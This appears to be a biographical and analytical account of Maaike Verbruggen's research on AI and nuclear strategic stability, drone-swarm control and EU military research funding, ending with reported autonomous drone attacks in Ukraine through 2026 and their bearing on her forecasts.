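A month before the procurement article, SIPRI published a chapter by Verbruggen on how AI could affect nuclear weapons. It appeared in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), which Petr Topychkanov edited after a workshop in Colombo. The volume is on South Asia, but her chapter covers the United States and its European allies. The volume uses "strategic stability" to mean that countries are confident adversaries cannot undermine their nuclear deterrent.

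She began with the submarines and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States were developing new missile submarines, in which AI would help with steering and underwater detection. In new combat aircraft, AI would filter data for the pilot, suggest courses of action and take over in an emergency. France and Germany planned a fighter for about 2040 that would fly with a swarm of drones. France and the United States said that, for the time being, all nuclear missions would be crewed.

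Most of the chapter, however, concerns AI in other military technology. Deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and states protect that ability largely by hiding their weapons. Russia, Britain and the United States rely on submarines for this. AI could make sonar better at finding submarines, or it could spot mobile missile launchers in satellite pictures. A state that thinks it can find and destroy its rival's weapons has more reason to strike first. The rival may fear losing any weapons it does not use, which gives it a reason to strike first as well. More precise conventional weapons add to the danger because they could destroy hardened launchers that previously only a nuclear weapon could.

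Planning software cut the time needed to deploy forces in the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991, but if leaders have military options sooner, civilian advisers have less time to argue against them. Fake satellite images of moving launchers could stir up public demands for retaliation. The American nuclear command network also uses satellites, so an attack meant to disrupt conventional operations could be mistaken for the start of a nuclear war.

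In this chapter, AI appears in almost every kind of military project. The obstacles of the year before matter less for many of these projects because armed forces and their contractors run them themselves, and so depend less on help from Silicon Valley. Verbruggen also denied that the change was revolutionary, since commanders had used software to support their decisions for decades. She saw no sign that AI would improve air defence enough to alter relations between nuclear powers.

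The argument depends on how much detection improves, which she did not estimate. Hiding may improve too, for instance if AI helps submarines avoid sonar or send out convincing decoys. But the incentive to strike first could grow even if the sensors work less well than expected, because governments act on what they think a rival can find. Topychkanov's contributors did not endorse the view that AI could cause a nuclear war in South Asia in the foreseeable future, but most of them agreed that bringing AI into India's and Pakistan's nuclear forces could affect stability there.

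## Drone swarms, later work and present post, 2019 to 2026

In *The Question of Swarms Control*, Verbruggen (2019) examined whether anyone could control a swarm of drones and explained to policymakers what engineers had learned about steering groups of robots. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, an EU-funded network of think tanks, published the fifteen-page paper in December 2019. The Franco-German fighter in her nuclear chapter, which appeared four months later, was to fly with a swarm of drones.

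### What makes a group of drones a swarm

Verbruggen defines a swarm as a group of robots that coordinate with one another to carry out a shared task. The robots exchange information and divide up the work, while the operator steers the group, or parts of it, instead of flying each drone. Drones that attack together without coordinating are at most a "proto-swarm".

Some swarms have a central planner that assigns tasks, either directly or through several layers of command. These swarms find adequate solutions quickly and are easier to plan for, but they depend on the planner. In other swarms, the machines vote, hold a kind of auction over who does what, or react to their neighbours, as birds in a flock do. These leaderless swarms keep working when the enemy jams the link to the operator, but they are harder to predict because each machine acts on what it can sense nearby.

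Armed forces therefore face an awkward choice, since the swarms most likely to survive a battle are also the hardest to control. Low cost causes a similar problem. European armed forces can afford only a few of their complex modern weapons, and swarms could give them large numbers again, for instance to overwhelm air defences or surround a warship. But a cheap drone has poorer sensors, radios and processors, so it can send less information to the person in charge.

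### Four problems of control

An operator has four main ways to steer a swarm. The simplest is to choose a ready-made behaviour from a "playbook", which Verbruggen expected to be the usual method in battle. The operator can also change a setting, such as the distance the drones keep from one another, or take over one drone and let the rest respond to it. The fourth way is to change what the drones perceive around them, for example by simulating a predator that they avoid. With most of these methods, the operator changes what individual drones do and hopes that the group reacts as intended.

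The first problem is the operator's workload. If each drone can be searching, attacking or returning, ten drones have 59,049 possible combinations of states, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Nobody can keep track of so many, so operators judge a swarm by its visible shape, which may not reflect much about how well it is doing. A European project called ASIMUT tried to reduce the workload on surveillance missions by having the drones process more of the data. But too much automation makes supervisors inattentive, a risk already raised in the mapping study.

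Interface design is the second problem, and Verbruggen illustrated it with two existing air defence systems. Commanders using Aegis, the system on the USS Vincennes, write their own rules for how it may operate before a mission, and someone must insert a physical key before it can fire a missile. Patriot crews choose from several preset modes on a screen. Aegis can therefore reflect the commander's intentions, while Patriot mostly reflects those of its designers and testers. A swarm with a playbook is closer to Patriot, so it may lack the right play if the situation changes in a way its designers did not foresee.

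The third problem is communication, because swarms have limited bandwidth and their signals often arrive late. If an operator sees a swarm beginning to break up and keeps ordering it to regroup, the repeated orders can scatter it further, because the drones are still carrying out the previous order. Sometimes it is best to wait, which engineers call "neglect benevolence". Verbruggen thought this made swarms a poor fit for tasks that need constant control or quick decisions, as many military tasks do.

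Finally, the group can behave in ways that nobody programmed. Engineers can check that each drone meets its specifications, but this does not tell them what a hundred drones will do together. They also program in some randomness so that the drones do not all make the same move at once. A surveillance swarm might stray into foreign airspace, where the other side could not easily tell whether it was armed and might treat it as an attack. Some researchers doubted that an operator could reliably call off a swarm that had started to behave dangerously. Verbruggen did not consider the problem unsolvable, and noted that engineers were working on ways to verify group behaviour.

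Most of the evidence came from simulations and laboratories, which lack the noise and interference that cause much of the trouble outdoors, so the real difficulties could be worse than the literature suggested. But two of the studies she cited to show that engineers neglected human control dated from 2009 and 2012, and she acknowledged that she did not know how much the situation had improved since.

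She also warned that a swarm operator with a slow link and crude sensors may not be able to check for civilians just before firing, as a drone pilot can. She added that drones that crash with their explosives intact could kill people later. She insisted that people must remain fully accountable for what a swarm does, but left open whether it was fair to blame an operator who could not properly control the weapon. One alternative is to hold responsible the commander who chose to use the swarm, or the ministry that bought it.

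### The EU as regulator and investor

Verbruggen addressed the paper to the EU because its diplomats were seeking a common position on autonomous weapons in Geneva while its research programmes were funding swarms. Ocean2020, a naval project that included swarms, received €35 million of the €90 million in the EU's preparatory programme for defence research. The rules of the planned European Defence Fund excluded lethal autonomous weapon systems, and none of the EU projects she found developed armed swarms. But someone could arm an unarmed swarm later, and one consortium had already proposed simulating a swarm attack on air defences.

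Her first set of recommendations went to the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service. She wanted it to put swarms on the agenda of the CCW talks, with technical and military experts to explain them. She argued that diplomats should not treat a swarm as a munition, because it can do far more after launch than a missile can and so needs some human control during that time. She said they should also look at how the operator relates to the swarm and how each drone relates to the group. A person may choose the target while the drones decide how to attack it, so a single scale of autonomy would miss some of the drones' decisions.

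The other recommendations were for the European Commission's new department for defence industry and space:

- give applicants for research money fuller guidance on human control, as part of the ethical and legal reviews they already had to pass;
- make clear who carries out the Article 36 review when several countries develop a weapon together;
- make human control a central part of swarm research, and pay for better interfaces, methods of verification and realistic tests.

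She also asked the diplomats and the new department to work closely together. The department came under the commissioner for the internal market, and she feared that the defence industry's interests would outweigh humanitarian concerns. Her proposals were modest given that worry. Most relied on the department to check its own projects, and none would stop the funding if the control problems could not be solved.

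An annex to Verbruggen's *European research on military swarms* lists 17 projects that the EU funded or coordinated and 15 that European governments or companies paid for. The EU list runs from a simulation of cooperating robots that began in 2007 to calls for proposals still open in 2019. It includes underwater robots, small satellites and ROBORDER, a swarm for border surveillance. Most of the weapons are in the second list, including Warmate, a loitering weapon that Rheinmetall showed on an unmanned ground vehicle, and a gliding weapon from the missile maker MBDA.

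Verbruggen warned that the lists were neither complete nor representative. Secrecy had probably hidden some projects, and it was not always clear whether a project involved a swarm or just several robots. The tables give no budgets and do not show which projects studied human control. She based her finding that human control got uneven attention on what the projects had published. It was a major theme in ASIMUT, for instance, but did not appear to be central in EuroSWARM, a surveillance project. A leaked ethical review of ROBORDER covered only whether the technology might spread, not whether EU states should use it.

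### The forecast

In the 2019 paper, Verbruggen wrote that operational military swarms were "a few decades away". The next year she wrote *Beyond the buzz*, a primer on swarms for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. According to the summary on the institute's page about her, AI could "eventually" bring larger numbers of drones to the fight.

She made the case at more length after the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan in autumn 2020, when journalists and think tanks reported swarms over Nagorno-Karabakh. Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, a February article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, replied that no true swarm had appeared on a battlefield. The drones in that war were pre-programmed or under remote control, and did not communicate with one another. She said the same of the light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, an Indian military demonstration and a Turkish attack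 on a Syrian convoy. She wrote that swarms were coming, but that readers should not expect one "any time soon".

Her definition helps counter hype, but outside observers would find it hard to apply. Coordination depends on the drones' software and radio traffic, which a video of twenty drones in the air does not show. Verbruggen conceded that what counts as a swarm was not always clear. She described an American test in which more than 100 small drones made decisions without human help, but held that its developers had not achieved a full swarm.

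One of her examples was a December 2020 test under Golden Horde, a US Air Force programme for weapons that work together. She reported that the mission failed because the weapons bombed the wrong target. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies* gives a slightly different account, in which an F-16 released two modified bombs that made contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Following rules that a mission planner had loaded, they ranked the jammer below other targets and together picked the two most important ones. A mistake in the software load kept the new coordinates from reaching the navigation system, so the bombs hit a preset fail-safe location.

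The coordination worked, at least according to the laboratory that developed it, but an error elsewhere in the software spoiled the attack. The test is therefore weaker evidence for her forecast than her summary suggests, though it shows how easily an attack can miss even when the coordination algorithm works. The test also involved only two weapons, which fits her point that researchers simplified their outdoor trials.

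Less than four months after her article, the programme tried again with six bombs from two aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) reported that the test met all three objectives. The bombs formed a larger network, a ground station sent them to a new target in flight, and two of them struck one location at the same moment. The change of target shows that people can keep some control after launch, as Verbruggen had wanted, as long as the communication link holds. However, the test took place at White Sands Missile Range, where conditions are much more orderly than in war.

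Verbruggen thought governments should discuss limits on swarms without waiting for a working one. The effects of a new technology are hard to foresee before it spreads, and once it has spread, it is hard to change how people use it. Most arms control treaties restrict individual weapons, but the danger of a swarm comes from how its parts act together. She suggested that arms controllers learn from armed forces, which had long thought in terms of networks, but she did not say what a rule for networks would look like.

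### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The first challenge to the forecast came within months. The chapter *Swarming Drones*, by the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn, identifies Israel's use of a swarm in May 2021 as the first in combat. If those drones coordinated with one another, Verbruggen's "not any time soon" was wrong. Calling them a swarm does not establish that they did, since much of her article showed how loosely people used the word.

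A second case became public on 10 June 2026, when New Scientist reported that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and two soldiers reportedly died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company and spoke at a press event. The Ukrainian embassy hosted the event, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

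Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the trial. In August, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the report as unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy makes drones for a living, and by his own account these sent back no video, so evidence for the deaths must come from another source.

It is unclear whether the ten drones were a swarm. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) calls them one in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion article published days before the Geneva review conference, but describes no coordination between them. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying there was "no connection to the drone at all". That rules out a link to an operator, but not radio contact between the drones, which none of these accounts mentions.

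Ten drones with the same target-recognition software, each searching the same area alone, could have produced the same result. The drones in the attack would count as a swarm in Verbruggen's sense only if they had coordinated, for instance by sharing what they found or dividing up the targets. From what is known, they fit her term "proto-swarm" better, and the attack does not refute her forecast.

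The Bakhmut case makes the forecast less reassuring. Verbruggen feared that operators would lose control of swarms through overload, weak communication links and unpredictable group behaviour. Near Bakhmut, the operators apparently gave up control at launch, which required no advanced coordination. Armed forces can get much of the destructive effect of large numbers from simple drones that do not coordinate with one another.

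In July 2026 a single Russian drone killed three Ukrainians in Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that its operators had programmed it to attack propane tanks at a petrol station, but that it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. It had no link to an operator. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reported that it ran on a minicomputer from the American chip company Nvidia, which does not sell the device in Russia but cannot keep it off the resale market. In this case a civilian product ended up in an autonomous weapon, despite the obstacles Verbruggen had described in 2019.

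"Any time soon" gives no date, so it is hard to disprove. "A few decades" is more specific, and now looks too long. By 2021, six bombs had coordinated on a test range, and by 2024 drones could reportedly find and kill people without a link to an operator. Combining these two abilities in a weapon that works under jamming is still hard, but it will probably happen before the 2040s.

### The 2022 chapter and her present post

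Verbruggen returned to the testing of AI weapons in a chapter for *Armament, Arms Control and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 book edited by Thomas Reinhold and Niklas Schörnig. Schörnig (2022), in *AI for Arms Control*, listed the chapter before publication as *No, not that Verification*, with a subtitle about the problems of testing, evaluating, validating and verifying AI in weapon systems. The title plays on two meanings of "verification", which arms controllers use for checking that states keep to a treaty and engineers use for checking that a machine meets its specifications.

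An undated biography on the Bulletin's website describes Verbruggen as a doctoral researcher at the VUB. On 31 August 2026 the university's Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy still listed her as a PhD researcher in emerging military technologies.
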